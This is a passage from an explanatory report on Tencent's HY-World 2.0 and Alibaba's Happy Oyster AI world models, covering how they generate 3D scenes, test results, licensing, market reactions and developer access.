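For example, if the first two splats each have an opacity of 0.6, the first supplies 60% of the colour and the second supplies 60% of the remaining 40%, or 24%. The other 16% comes from whatever lies behind them. This soft blending suits leaves, hair and weathered stone, but splats have no hard surface for a foot or a bullet to hit.

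A mesh, the usual form of 3D asset in games, has a continuous surface made of joined triangles. HY-World 2.0 therefore displays the scene with splats but uses a mesh to detect the player's collisions. The HY-World team calls this mesh coarse and simplifies it so that it loads quickly. It falls well short of the detailed, textured model that an artist would make for a finished game.

### From a sentence to a scene

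When the user supplies only text or a single picture, HY-World 2.0 has to generate most of the scene, which it does in four stages.

The first stage makes a panorama, an image that covers every direction from one spot, including straight up and down. The model for this, HY-Pano 2.0, learned from real panoramas and from scenes rendered in Unreal Engine. HY-World 1.0 needed the focal length of the camera that took the user's picture, which many pictures do not record. HY-Pano 2.0 instead learned from examples how an ordinary picture fits into a panorama. The left and right edges of the panorama must meet without a seam, so the model treats them as adjacent while generating the image, then blends the pixels along the join.

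The second stage, WorldNav, plans where a camera should go to see what the panorama misses, such as the back of a house. The software first estimates how far away everything in the panorama is, which gives a rough point cloud and mesh. Qwen3-VL, a model that can interpret images, then picks out the landmarks and obstacles. Qwen3-VL comes from Alibaba, so Tencent's rival to Happy Oyster relies on an Alibaba model. Recast, an open-source tool that game developers use to guide computer-controlled characters, works out where the camera could travel without hitting anything.

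WorldNav then plans up to 35 camera paths. Some swing around the scene, some circle a landmark, and some go to the farthest point the camera can reach, which is useful in streets and corridors. Others look down from above or aim at places where the rough mesh is stretched, a sign that the panorama did not show what was there.

In the third stage, a video model called WorldStereo 2.0 generates what the camera would see along each path. It makes only keyframes, which are widely spaced images, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical and add little information about shape. Video models usually compress several frames together, which blurs detail when the camera moves fast, so WorldStereo compresses each keyframe separately.

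The main difficulty at this stage is keeping a house the same on every path. WorldStereo uses two kinds of memory for this. The point cloud from the panorama fixes the general layout, and a store of earlier images provides the details. The software picks stored images that show the same area and places them next to the frames it is making, so that the model can copy details such as the brickwork pattern. Happy Oyster has to keep a street consistent while the user is watching, whereas WorldStereo can take several minutes and has the whole route in advance.

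The fourth stage turns the images into one 3D scene. A model called WorldMirror 2.0 estimates the depth of each pixel, meaning its distance from the camera. These estimates have the right proportions, but their scale can differ from that of the panorama. The software corrects each image with two numbers:

corrected depth = γ × estimated depth + β

If two objects at estimated depths of 4 and 8 lie at 7 and 13 in the panorama's point cloud, then γ is 1.5 and β is 1, and the same correction applies to the rest of the image. The software actually does this calculation with the inverse of depth, which fits nearby objects better. It then places splats at the corrected points and adjusts them until pictures of the splats match the generated images. Finally, it extracts the mesh from the splats.

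The whole process took 712 seconds, or almost 12 minutes, on Nvidia's H20 chips, although the report's text rounds this down to 10 minutes. The HY-World team did not state how many chips it used, so the cost per scene is unknown.

A user who already has a video of a real place, or photographs of it from several sides, can skip most of this, because WorldMirror 2.0 reconstructs the place directly from the images. A studio could use it to copy a real street but not to create an imaginary one. In the team's speed test, it processed 32 small images in just under a second on four chips.

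### What Tencent's tests found

The HY-World team ran the tests itself, mostly on one stage at a time. For the panoramas, it used software to score image quality and how well each image matched the prompt or picture. Given a picture, HY-Pano 2.0 beat HY-World 1.0 and two outside models on all five measures. Given text, it came first on three of five, and HY-World 1.0 scored slightly higher on the other two.

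A second test checked whether the generated views followed the planned camera path, using difficult camera movements and 100 images unlike those in the training data. WorldStereo 2.0 had a rotation error of 0.492, compared with 0.762 for its predecessor. The two models behind HY-World 1.5, Tencent's streaming system, had errors of about 3.5, roughly seven times that of WorldStereo 2.0. This is the report's closest comparison between the two kinds of product, and the slower method did better. The comparison isn't quite fair, because HY-World 1.5 was built to respond in real time.

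The most demanding test measured 3D shape. Each model received one photograph of a real scene, generated further views and built a point cloud from them. The team compared this point cloud with one calculated from many real photographs. Precision is the share of generated points that lie close to a real one, and recall is the share of real points that have a generated one close by. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low.

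| One-photograph test | WorldStereo 2.0, F1 | Best other model, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| MipNeRF360 scenes | 51.27 | 42.60 (FlashWorld) |
| Tanks and Temples scenes | 41.43 | 36.73 (SEVA) |

The lead is clear on MipNeRF360. The margin on Tanks and Temples is less certain because SEVA's published precision, recall and F1 score can't all be right. The F1 score is higher than the average of the other two, which is impossible because F1 is their harmonic mean.

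Even on MipNeRF360, WorldStereo's precision was only 43%, so more than half the points it generated were not close to a real surface. This matters less for a games studio. One photograph cannot show the back of a church, so a model that invents a believable back scores lower if it doesn't match the real one. A designer making an imaginary church needs the back to be plausible and to join up with the front.

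Adding both kinds of memory made the images agree much more closely. It raised PSNR, a score for how closely two images match, from 16.13 to 20.94 decibels, which means the average squared error fell by about two thirds. In another experiment, on ten scenes, the team reduced the number of splats from 6 million to about 1.4 million with almost no loss of quality. This matters for games because fewer splats are faster to draw.

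WorldMirror 2.0 improved most on large images. Its score for working out camera positions rose from 66.29 to 86.89 out of 100 at the highest resolution, where the previous version had done badly. At medium resolution, the score rose by less than half a point, and the new version was slightly worse than the old one at producing images from new viewpoints.

For complete scenes, the team compared HY-World 2.0 with Marble, a commercial product from the American company World Labs. The team wrote that HY-World 2.0 matched the user's picture more closely and showed finer detail. It supported this with pictures of selected scenes, without scores or a blind vote, so the evidence shows that the two are comparable in quality but not which is better. The team also did not measure how long an artist would need to make a scene usable in a game, which a studio would most want to know.

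### What was open, and when

Tencent described HY-World 2.0 as open-source from the first day, and CnTechPost's *Tencent open-sources HY-World 2.0 to turn text into playable 3D worlds* (2026) repeated this in its headline. On 16 April, however, developers could download only WorldMirror 2.0, the part that reconstructs a place from existing images. The parts that turn text into a world came out in May, according to the release log on Tencent's developer page.

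| Stage | Time per scene | Size of model | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panorama (HY-Pano 2.0) | 15 seconds | about 80 billion parameters | 11 May |
| Camera paths (WorldNav) | 182 seconds | uses other developers' models | 18 May |
| New views (WorldStereo 2.0) | 286 seconds | about 17 billion | 18 May |
| Reconstruction and alignment (WorldMirror 2.0) | 102 seconds | about 1.2 billion | 16 April (model) |
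| Fitting the splats | 127 seconds | none | 18 May |

In the usual 16-bit format, 80 billion parameters take up 160 gigabytes, far more than the graphics card in a gaming PC can hold. Tencent also released a smaller panorama model with about 425 million parameters. Judging by its name, it appears to be an add-on to one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

Until May, studios could use Tencent's world generator only through its Hunyuan 3D website, where users could apply for access, Zhitong Finance reported. In April, the generator was therefore hardly more open than Happy Oyster, which also accepted users by application.

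After 18 May, a studio with suitable hardware could run HY-World 2.0 on its own computers and keep its unreleased concept art in-house. Happy Oyster's users had to upload their material and grant Alibaba's operating company a permanent licence to it.

Tencent limits how its models can be used, though, and writes a separate licence for each one. Its earlier licences show what a commercial studio should check before using HY-World 2.0. The licence for Hunyuan3D 2.0 (Tencent, 2025) does not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. A studio in Berlin therefore gets no rights from it, and a studio elsewhere would need to find out whether it could sell a game with the generated assets in Europe. The licence for Tencent's image model, HunyuanImage 3.0, excludes the same places (Tencent, 2025).

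The Hunyuan3D 2.0 licence also requires a company to ask Tencent for a separate licence, which Tencent can refuse, if the company's products together had more than 1 million monthly users when the model came out. This requirement would apply to most of Tencent's large competitors but not to a small studio. Many programmers would not call software with such conditions open-source, a term they usually reserve for software that anybody may use for any purpose.

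### AI in Tencent's own games

Tencent needs no licence for its own model, and it has some of the world's largest game studios to try it in. It has made several general claims about using AI there. Tencent said in its annual results that AI had sped up the making of game content, and Tencent Cloud said in January 2026 that Hunyuan models were used in over 900 "internal Tencent business scenarios", including games. Tencent Cloud also said that AI had contributed to a 22.8% rise in games revenue in the third quarter of 2025. That figure appears to be the growth of the whole games business, and Tencent Cloud did not estimate how much of it came from AI.

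At GDC 2026, the annual Game Developers Conference, Tencent presented its 3D engine as part of a set of AI products for making game content. It said businesses could use the engine to turn text, images or sketches into 3D assets within minutes. It also showed ACE, an anti-cheating system that uses AI to detect suspicious behaviour by players. Tencent was offering both to developers outside its own studios.

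Tencent recommended HY-World 2.0 for maps, early versions of levels and preparing assets, but Lin noted that the company did not disclose whether any particular game was using the model. Cheng, writing in March about Tencent's case for AI in games, found the effect on earnings still uncertain. Most likely, Tencent's studios were using AI every day for smaller jobs, while models that generate whole worlds were still being tested.

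### A village for a prototype

Suppose a three-person studio is planning a game about a child who goes missing from a mountain village. It has one painting of the village square and needs a place where a test player can walk around and look for clues.

Happy Oyster is a quick way for the studio to find out what the game should feel like. In Wandering mode, the designer could upload the painting and walk around in it, reportedly for up to a minute, then try again with snow on the roofs or with a fishing village instead. In Directing mode, the designer could bring in a storm or send a villager running across the square, and the video would have sound.

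Afterwards the studio would have ideas and perhaps a recording of the village. It could play the recording in Unity or Unreal as a flat video, but the test player could not walk through the village and the designer could not move the bakery. The studio would still have to build all the scenery and program the whole game.

At the speed Tencent measured, HY-World 2.0 would turn the same painting into a scene in about 12 minutes. The designer could first explore it on Tencent's website, where a character can walk around without a time limit and collide with walls, according to 李 in *腾讯发布并开源混元世界模型 2.0 可一键生成3D空间*. The studio could then export the splats and the mesh to Unity or Unreal, which load meshes directly but have generally needed a plug-in to display splats. By drawing the splats over an invisible mesh, the studio would have a walkable village, perhaps within a day, where a standard game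 character could cross the square, climb the church steps and stop at a wall.

Tencent calls such assets "fully editable", which is true only in a limited sense. An artist can delete splats or cut the mesh, but the software extracts the mesh from the whole scene, so the bakery is not a separate object. To move it, the artist would have to cut it out of both the splats and the mesh, then patch the hole behind it. There are also no rooms behind the doors unless a camera path went inside.

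The lighting is also fixed. Each splat has the same colour from every angle. The HY-World team chose this simplification because the generated images showed hardly any reflections. The windows would not glint as the player walked past, and the shadows painted on the square would stay if the designer changed day to night. This hardly matters for a prototype, but for the finished game the studio would probably rebuild the village from separate houses, either its own or from a ready-made set, and use the generated scene as a guide.

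The studio would also have to add the villagers, their dialogue, the sound, the clues and the rules for finding them. But it could start on these straight away in a game engine, using a village that stays the same from one test to the next.

The studio might well use both products. HY-World 2.0 could build its scene from a still taken from Happy Oyster's video, so the designer could look at ten villages in Alibaba's product and then build the best one in Tencent's.

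## How the press, analysts and investors read the launch, April and May 2026

The idea that Happy Oyster was a challenge to Tencent came from journalists, most prominently from Ding's Bloomberg story on the day of the launch. Ding attributed three statements to Alibaba: that Happy Oyster can help produce films, video content and games, that ATH developed it, and that only a limited group could use it so far. Ding gave no source for the opening claim that Alibaba was expanding its products "to challenge Tencent Holdings Ltd", and quoted no Alibaba manager or analyst in support of it, so it was the reporter's own reading of the launch.

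The "turf" in the headline could mean games, as most readers would probably assume, or AI, since the only Tencent product Ding named was the Hunyuan3D series of AI models. In the second sense, the headline means that Alibaba had entered a field of AI in which Tencent was already active. That is true, but it is a much smaller claim, and Ding placed Google's Genie in the same field. The story did not mention HY-World 2.0, which Tencent released that day and which would have been the best evidence of a rivalry.

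### How other outlets changed the story

Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news service, reported nearly the same facts but described the competition more carefully. It wrote that Alibaba faced "direct competition" from Tencent and Google "in the world model sector", and that Happy Oyster was aimed at producing game and film content. Making content is only part of the games business, because a publisher also has to find players, run the servers and sell things to existing players.

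Yahoo Finance's *Alibaba Just Launched New AI Models for Video Games*, an article for prospective Alibaba investors, did not make this distinction. It described Happy Oyster as a model for developing video games and said it put Alibaba "in direct competition with gaming giant Tencent". The wording is close to Wallstreetcn's, but an investor would take it to mean that the two companies were now competing for the same games revenue.

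Other outlets made plainer mistakes. tbreak called Happy Oyster Alibaba's "major entry into generative AI for creative industries", although HappyHorse had topped a video ranking nine days earlier and the Wan video models were older still. It also suggested that Happy Oyster might replace several specialised film and game tools. TelecomLive's *Meet Happy Oyster* confused the product with HappyHorse, reporting that Happy Oyster had gone viral under the pseudonym HappyHorse-1.0. This credited Happy Oyster with winning a blind test it had never entered, when no outsider had published any measurement of it. More usefully, the article compared Happy Oyster with HY-World 2.0.

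### Share prices on 16 April

Alibaba's shares closed up 5.60% at HK$135.80 in Hong Kong on launch day, according to LB Select's *Hong Kong Stocks Close* (2026). The Star's *Alibaba moves onto Tencent’s turf with AI model for 3D video* (2026), a later copy of the Bloomberg story, added that the shares had risen as much as 5.8% and had outperformed a broader rally.

Tencent's shares also rose, by 3.61% to HK$517. This almost exactly matched the rise in the Hang Seng Tech Index, which tracks large technology companies listed in Hong Kong. If investors had expected Alibaba to take business from Tencent, Tencent's shares should have lagged behind those of similar companies. The table compares these moves with the falls in American games shares after Google opened Project Genie in January.

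| Date | Company or index | Change at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2026 | Alibaba | +5.60% |
| 16 April 2026 | Tencent | +3.61% |
| 16 April 2026 | Baidu | +7.69% |
| 16 April 2026 | Hang Seng Tech Index | +3.67% |
| 16 April 2026 | Hang Seng Index (whole market) | +1.72% |
| 30 January 2026 | Unity (game engine) | −24.22% |
| 30 January 2026 | Roblox (platform for user-made games) | −13.17% |
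| 30 January 2026 | Take-Two (publisher) | −7.93% |

Alibaba beat the technology index by almost two percentage points, which accounts for about HK$2.50 of its HK$7.20 gain. Happy Oyster may have contributed to that, but Alibaba had other good news. GMT Eight's *Rising Compute Costs Drive Industry Price Increases* (2026) linked the gains in Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent to a round of price rises for AI models and cloud services, in which Alibaba Cloud was raising its fees by up to 7%. Higher fees bring in money from existing customers immediately, while Happy Oyster did not yet have a published price. The cloud explanation also fits Baidu, which rose more than Alibaba or Tencent. LB Select attributed Baidu's gain to its AI cloud business, where the bank Citi expected revenue to grow by more than 40%.

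The whole market was rising too. The Hang Seng Index had already gained on the two previous days, helped by cheaper oil and hopes for talks between the United States and Iran, according to Trading Economics' *Hang Seng Extends Rally to Third Session* (2026). Wallstreetcn's report on Happy Oyster also seems to have appeared just after the main trading session ended, so many investors probably bought the shares before they heard of the product.

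Tencent's shares rose exactly as much as their index, so the gain needs no special explanation, although LB Select partly credited HY-World 2.0, along with an upgraded programme for AI apps inside WeChat. One day's prices don't show how much of a move came from a product launch rather than from cloud fees, oil or diplomacy, so they are poor evidence of what investors thought about Happy Oyster.

### The fall in games shares after Project Genie

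Investors had reacted much more strongly to a similar product eleven weeks earlier. On 29 January 2026 Google opened Project Genie, its streaming world model, to American subscribers of a plan costing $125 a month. The next day, shares in Unity fell 21%, Roblox over 12% and Take-Two 10%, according to *Videogame stocks slide on Google’s AI model*, a Reuters report from that afternoon (Kachwala, 2026). Peters gives similar figures for the close in *Video Game Stocks Fall After Google Announces AI World-Generation Tool*.

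Video Games Chronicle's *Numerous video game company share prices dropped following Google’s Project Genie AI rollout* reported that Unity's share price had dropped 35% at its lowest point. But the prices it gave, $38.40 at the previous close and $27.80 at the low, work out to a drop of about 28%.

Shares in Unity, which sells a game engine, fell about three times as far as shares in Take-Two, which publishes Grand Theft Auto. Roblox, which provides both the tools for making games and the place to play them, was in between. Investors apparently saw world models as a bigger threat to toolmakers than to publishers. Three companies are a small sample, but the order fits the view that a product like Happy Oyster competes mainly with other tools.

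The falls in share prices reflected investors' fears, as no games company had yet lost a sale to Genie. Sherwood News' *Video game experts say Google’s Project Genie isn’t an industry killer* (2026) described them as part of a wider pattern that winter, in which investors responded to each new AI product by selling shares in whatever industry it seemed to affect.

Tencent's shares did not fall like this in April. By then, investors had had more than two months to think about world models, and they knew that Tencent made its own. Happy Oyster was also open to fewer people than Genie. Any of these could explain the difference.

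### What analysts said

Named analysts said very little in public about Happy Oyster, and Ding and Wallstreetcn quoted none in their launch reports. Analysts said much more about Genie, and much of it applies to Happy Oyster because both products stream video in response to the user's movements. Genie's sessions lasted one minute, the same limit Alibaba reportedly set for Wandering mode, but Genie's picture was sharper.

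Most of these analysts thought investors had overreacted. Dylan Becker of the investment bank William Blair called the concerns "overblown", Video Games Chronicle reported. Robert Coolbrith of Evercore ISI wrote that investors had largely ignored creativity and the social side of open-world games, which people play because others do. Andrew Marok of Raymond James, who raised his rating on Take-Two, described world models to clients as "an additional tool in the content-creation stack", according to Sherwood News. He thought Take-Two's value depended less on its ability to create a game than on its ability to deliver it to a huge audience, with reliable rules, multiplayer and regular updates.

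Piotr Poniatowski of mBank called Genie a "one-minute-long walking simulator generator" because users could not crouch, climb, dodge or shoot. Joost van Dreunen, who runs the analytics firm Aldora and teaches games strategy at New York University, argued that companies' lasting value comes from "proprietary engines, live operations, and deeply rooted player communities", which take years to build.

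Better models would weaken some of these arguments more than others. Poniatowski's objection holds only until a model offers longer sessions and more actions, and developers were working on both. Marok's point about reliable rules is harder to overcome, unless a developer combines the model with a game engine. Van Dreunen's argument would apply even to a perfect world model, because it could not make a player's friends switch to the new game.

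### How game developers responded

No well-known game developer appears to have commented publicly on Happy Oyster that spring, when few of them could have tried it. Their views on world models in general come from the argument over Google's Genie. Andrew Green, the chief executive of Storygrounds, said the fall in gaming shares that Genie set off "tells you everything about how little Wall Street understands games", according to PocketGamer.biz's *Google's Project Genie sparks fall in gaming shares*. The consultant Eric Kress questioned Google's record in games, a doubt that would apply less to Alibaba, which had its own games studio.

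Matthew Bromberg, Unity's chief executive, gave the fullest answer in a post that Video Games Chronicle reproduced. He argued that world models' output is too unpredictable for games that must play the same way every time. Unity would therefore use the models' video as raw material. He wrote that Unity's AI agents could already build scenes from ordinary video, and that video from a user-controlled camera would improve the results. Developers would then add the physics, rules, networking and payments in Unity's engine.

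Bromberg's description of what such models lack is accurate and matches what Roblox has said about them, although he had a strong motive to reassure, because his company had just lost almost a quarter of its market value. It is less certain how well Unity's agents could turn a streamed video into a usable scene, since any inconsistency in the video would carry over into the scene.

Players may also limit how far studios adopt such tools. Sherwood News reported that in December 2025 the publisher Running With Scissors cancelled a planned game after people objected to AI-generated graphics in its trailer. That month the Indie Game Awards withdrew its Game of the Year prize from Clair Obscur: Expedition 33 because the developer had launched the game with some AI-generated textures. Both cases are Western, and Chinese players may be more tolerant. A studio that used Happy Oyster only to try out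 ideas would run less risk, because none of the video would reach players.

### Tencent's silence

Tencent does not seem to have responded publicly to Happy Oyster. Its first opportunity before a large audience of investors was its results call on 13 May. Analysts from ten banks, including Citigroup, JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs, asked questions, but neither the transcript, Tencent's *TCEHY Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), nor Dolphin Research's condensed version, *Tencent (Trans)* (2026), mentions Happy Oyster, Alibaba or world models.

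The analysts' silence is more telling than the managers', because managers often avoid naming rivals. The analysts could have asked whether Alibaba threatened Tencent's games, as Bloomberg had suggested four weeks earlier, but they asked about other things. Several wanted to know when Tencent's spending on AI would pay off. Lim (2026), in *Tencent’s AI push gets harder to price after muted first quarter*, reported that new AI products had reduced Tencent's operating profit for the quarter by RMB8.8 billion and that its revenue had fallen short of analysts' expectations.

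William Packer of BNP Paribas asked how generative AI was affecting Tencent's games in China. James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, replied that it lets the company produce more content faster. Some of this content makes a game more enjoyable, and some earns money directly, such as outfits that players buy for their characters. Mitchell said the aim was extra revenue, and any improvement in profit margins would be "a happy output". Earlier in the call, he had said AI helped games most in making and animating 3D assets, guiding players inside the game, and rendering more realistic graphics, but he did not mention designing whole worlds.

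The question on the call most relevant to Happy Oyster came from Thomas Chong of Jefferies, who asked about AI drama. Mitchell suggested that AI was disrupting very short series more than the long dramas in which Tencent Video is strong. Happy Oyster's interactive short series would be among those he considered more exposed. He also said that studios could increasingly use the same 3D assets for a game and an animated series. Tencent had commissioned eight of the ten most popular animated series in China that quarter, and it was already using generative AI to storyboard them. A film maker at Tencent would have had little need for Happy Oyster as a storyboarding tool, but an independent producer might have had more.

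### Whether a tool competes with a publisher

The best evidence for Ding's use of "turf" is the overlap between the two companies' AI products. Alibaba named game prototyping as a use for Happy Oyster, and Tencent recommended HY-World 2.0 for early versions of game levels. A small studio with a limited budget for AI tools might have to choose between the two products. Tencent showed its interest in this field on its March results call, when it predicted that its 3D, image and world models would benefit from its own data and its many uses for them.

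However, this was a very small part of Tencent's business. Before the May results, analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence wrote that they did not expect "significant external revenue from AI" at Tencent in 2026, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Chinese tech giant Tencent sees Q1 profit jump after AI bets* (2026). Tencent earned so little in this market that Alibaba could hardly take much revenue from it. On the May call, Mitchell said Tencent had deliberately put its own products ahead of cloud customers when allocating scarce AI chips, but planned to offer outsiders more computing later in the year. In the spring, therefore, Alibaba was selling AI computing to other companies while Tencent kept most of its own.

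Games, by contrast, brought Tencent RMB45.4 billion in China and RMB18.8 billion abroad in the first quarter, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s First-Quarter Profit Jumps 21% as Capex Tops USD4.4 Billion* (2026). Among the evergreen titles, Honour of Kings had a record quarter for player spending, which Mitchell credited to new outfits inspired by the Silk Road. Peacekeeper Elite peaked at 90 million daily users, helped by a new mode, partnerships with brands such as Ferrari and a growing collection of player-made content.

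Delta Force shows what can damage this income. In October 2025 players complained that the shooter was unfair. It received more than 500,000 negative reviews at one point, and its revenue for a single day fell by over 60%, Cheng reported, citing the Chinese business outlet 36Kr. Players were angry about how Tencent ran the game, and producing scenery faster would not have fixed that. By February the game had set a new monthly record for player spending, according to Tencent.

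Happy Oyster could still hurt Tencent indirectly. If prototypes became much cheaper, small studios could try more ideas, and some might become hits that drew players away. This is a serious argument because the number of players barely grows, so a new game has to win time from an old one. But a prototype is a small part of the cost of a game that millions of people play, and Happy Oyster did nothing to reduce the rest. Other companies were also lowering costs. Bromberg told investors in February that Unity's upgraded AI would let developers create complete casual games from written instructions, Sherwood News reported.

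Tencent would also benefit from cheaper prototypes, whether its studios made them with Tencent's own models or with Happy Oyster. It could gain more from a good idea than a small studio could, because it owned a large publisher with an existing audience of players.

Alibaba's later decision to sell its game development arm makes it even less likely that the company meant to challenge Tencent as a publisher. *Alibaba’s $2 billion gaming exit signals where Beijing wants its money* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Alibaba was selling the arm for more than $2 billion, which would end its in-house game development. If Alibaba had wanted Happy Oyster to help it win players from Tencent, it would have had good reason to keep its own studio.

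## June and July 2026: version 1.0 and access for developers

Alibaba released version 1.0 of Happy Oyster to the public on 17 June 2026, two months after announcing it, and offered it to companies and developers through Model Studio on 19 July. After the June release, anyone with a phone number could register on the Chinese website, and users received free credits each day they logged in, the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元 reported in *阿里又放大招！一句话，造一个能走进去的世界* (2026). In April, people had to join a waitlist.

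The API arrived about two weeks after the early-July date that 新智元 had given. 每日经济新闻's *阿里云百炼正式上线HappyOyster 1.0* (2026) announced a "formal" launch in its headline, but the report, which drew on Alibaba Cloud's official social media account, described a limited test. 证券时报's *HappyOyster 1.0来了，现已登陆百炼，开启灰测* mentioned the limited test in its headline. Neither newspaper reported how many developers Alibaba gave access. July still mattered more than June for studios and app makers, because Alibaba had previously offered them no way to build Happy Oyster into their own products.

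### What version 1.0 added

Adventure mode replaced Wandering, which let the user move through a scene and look around. In Adventure, the user's character can also sprint, crouch, jump, attack, drive vehicles and use weapons, according to 新智元. Piotr Poniatowski of mBank had complained earlier in the year that Google's Genie lacked several of these actions.

新智元 illustrated the new mode with a series of videos. In one, two men fight in an underground boxing gym, and one staggers backwards after taking a punch. In another, a character in a dungeon uses a torch, and the light around him changes to match. In a third, a character opens the door of a vintage car, gets in and drives away. The outlet presented the videos as its own tests, but it showed only successes and did not report how many attempts it made, so the videos show what Happy Oyster can do but not how reliably it does so.

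Sessions were not much longer than in April. Alibaba promised just over a minute in Adventure and three minutes in Directing. Directing users could now attach a picture to an instruction to keep a character's appearance the same for the whole three minutes.

CnTechPost had already reported in April that Happy Oyster generated sound together with the picture. Reports on version 1.0 gave the sound more attention, with examples such as stones crunching underfoot and an engine roaring as a car speeds up.

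The larger changes were in Directing. A user can now pause the video at any moment, go back to an earlier point and take the story in another direction, while Happy Oyster keeps the original version. Alibaba had not announced a way to go back in April, so a user who disliked the last twenty seconds would probably have had to start again. IT之家 reported that users can also export a video after the session in either mode.

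### How rewinding works

The June article also explained more of the design than Alibaba had in April. Happy Oyster compresses the current condition of the scene into a compact summary, which engineers call a latent state. It combines this summary with the user's latest action to produce the next stretch of video, then updates the summary:

current state + user's action → next state

The summary is data, so the service can store copies of it. It can rewind by loading an old copy and continuing from there, or split a story in two by loading the same copy twice and applying a different instruction each time.

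The documentation from fal, which sold developers access to version 1.0, is consistent with this explanation. Developers can rewind only in four-second steps, so asking to return to the 14th second should take them to the 12th. Happy Oyster probably stores a copy of the summary every four seconds.

This is closer to the saved state of a game than anything Alibaba had described in April, but it still lacks much that a game developer would want. In a game engine, the developer can look up how many coins a player has and change the number. A latent state is a set of numbers without labels such as "coins", and what it retains depends on the model's training. fal documents no command for reading facts from it or writing them to it.

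To keep people and objects consistent, Happy Oyster also stores a representation of each important one and refers to it throughout the session. 新智元 compares this representation to an identity card. A woman who leaves the picture and returns two minutes later should then have the same face and coat. The method is sensible because a fixed reference does not pick up the small errors that build up from one stretch of video to the next. 新智元 gave no measurements of how well it works.

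The article contrasts the model with game engines most sharply on cause and effect. In its example, the user presses the attack key, the blow lands, the opponent falls, dust rises and a nearby wine glass drops. Nobody scripted this sequence, because the model learned in training what tends to follow a blow. This saves a studio a lot of work if it just wants a lively fight, but a designer whose puzzle depends on the glass breaking cannot ensure that it falls.

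新智元 also wrote that Happy Oyster needs no fixed list of actions, because key presses and ordinary language enter the model in the same way. But in fal's documentation for outside developers, Adventure takes set commands for moving, turning and interacting, and only Directing takes free text.

### From film makers to app makers

The uses Alibaba promoted also changed. In April, the company's own announcement, *Alibaba Launches HappyOyster, a World Model Product for Real-Time Immersive Creation* (Mo), recommended Happy Oyster for real-time film making, interactive drama and game concept prototyping. In July, IT之家 reported that the model did especially well at companionship with digital characters, drama and stage performance, and first-person simulated experiences. Companies could use it to build playable worlds, interactive dramas and AI companions.

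Interactive drama is the only use that clearly appears on both lists. Film making was no longer listed, although Alibaba still compared Directing to shooting a film. Playable worlds had replaced game prototypes, which shifted the audience from the people making a game to the people playing it.

In its June article, which came between the two, 新智元 still recommended Happy Oyster for prototypes and wrote that it could cut the work from weeks to hours. It also suggested using it for virtual companions, interactive short dramas, live streaming and tourism, including visits to places nobody can film, such as a palace on the sea floor.

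By July, Alibaba was looking for companies that would show generated video to the public inside their own apps. This makes commercial sense because Alibaba sells computing. A game designer might need ten minutes of video to settle on the look of a village, while an app with 10,000 users might need thousands of hours a week. The change may partly reflect the audience, since Model Studio's customers are developers and Alibaba would naturally tell them about apps. But Alibaba had also built kits for phones, which a film director planning a scene would hardly need.

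The new uses were somewhat closer to Tencent's business, because people who spend an evening with an AI companion or an interactive drama have less time for Honour of Kings or Tencent Video. However, the app's owner would be the one competing with Tencent for that time, with Alibaba as its supplier.

### Building an app

Developers need two pieces of software to use Happy Oyster. One runs on the developer's server and manages worlds through Alibaba's API. The other is a software development kit (SDK), a package of ready-made code that runs in the user's app, with versions for Android, iOS and the web. IT之家 reported that the SDK handles the connection, video display and user commands.

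fal documented the web version in detail. Its own example is "a detective adventure in a rainy cyberpunk city". The developer's server sends this description to the API, together with the mode and a choice of first-person or third-person view. The developer can also supply a picture for the first frame, or describe the place and the character separately, with a picture of each. Creating the world takes between 30 seconds and two minutes, after which the server has an ID for it.

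When a player wants to enter, the server requests a session. It receives a single-use ticket and a temporary pass, and sends both to the player's app. This way, the developer's account key never leaves the server. If the key were in the app, a player could copy it and generate video at the developer's expense.

The app then connects directly to the system that runs the model. The video arrives over WebRTC, a standard browsers also use for video calls, and does not pass through the developer's server. A small studio can therefore offer the game without its own equipment for streaming video to thousands of people, but it depends entirely on someone else's equipment to do so.

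To make the detective walk forward while looking to the right, the app sends one command with three parts: "Front" for movement, "Mouse_Right" for the camera and "None" for interaction. It sends another command when the player releases the keys. In Directing, the app sends a sentence instead, such as fal's "A giant robotic dinosaur suddenly appears". In both modes, the user sees the result in the live video.

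In Directing, the developer also chooses 480p or 720p, steady or fast camera movement, and a calm, normal or dramatic style of storytelling. The developer can write the story in advance, as a list of characters and up to 45 acts. fal does not give a length for an act, but if each lasted one four-second step, 45 acts would fill three minutes.

While the video runs, the developer's software must send a signal about every five seconds to show that the player is still there. If the signals stop for too long, the session expires and the player has to start a new one. At the end, the server can fetch a recording with or without a watermark, and with or without the text of the user's instructions. In April, the terms for individual users forbade removing a watermark without permission.

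Approved customers can also ask for looser screening of their prompts and pictures. That could help makers of horror films and war games, whom Alibaba's content rules in April might have excluded, but fal does not say what the looser screening allows.

The world's ID remains valid, so the detective can return to the same city the next day, and anyone else who has the ID can visit it. But fal describes no way to begin a session where an earlier one ended. If the detective breaks a window on Monday, the developer cannot keep it broken on Tuesday, except perhaps by creating a new world with a broken window. fal also describes no way to put two players in the same session, so they could each walk through their own copy of the city but would not meet.

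### A kart race from fal's tutorial

fal also had a web page where people who don't write code could create and play worlds. In *How To Create Games With AI*, Heyn uses it to make three games. The tutorial is partly an advertisement, since Heyn works on search marketing at fal, which sold access to Happy Oyster and offers to help the makers of world models sell to large companies. It is still useful because it gives the full prompts and settings.

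The simplest of the three is a cartoon race. A small bear rides a futuristic motorcycle along a raised track of coloured glass panels, past palm trees, waterfalls and dinosaur sculptures. The prompt specifies a low camera close behind the motorcycle, a wide picture, a small map on the right of the screen and a lap counter in the lower left corner that reads "3/3".

The user first generates a still picture from this prompt with an image model. On fal's page for Happy Oyster, they open the "compose" tab, paste in the same prompt, select the third-person view, upload the picture as the first frame and create the world. Heyn says it takes a couple of minutes. The W, A, S and D keys move the character, and the arrow keys turn the camera. Shift is for sprinting, Space for jumping and F for fighting.

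Happy Oyster continues from the first picture, so the camera angle in that picture matters a great deal. For another game in the tutorial, Heyn recommends placing the camera just behind the character. Pressing W should then move the character away from the camera, as in most third-person games. If the picture showed the bear from the front, the same key might move it towards the player.

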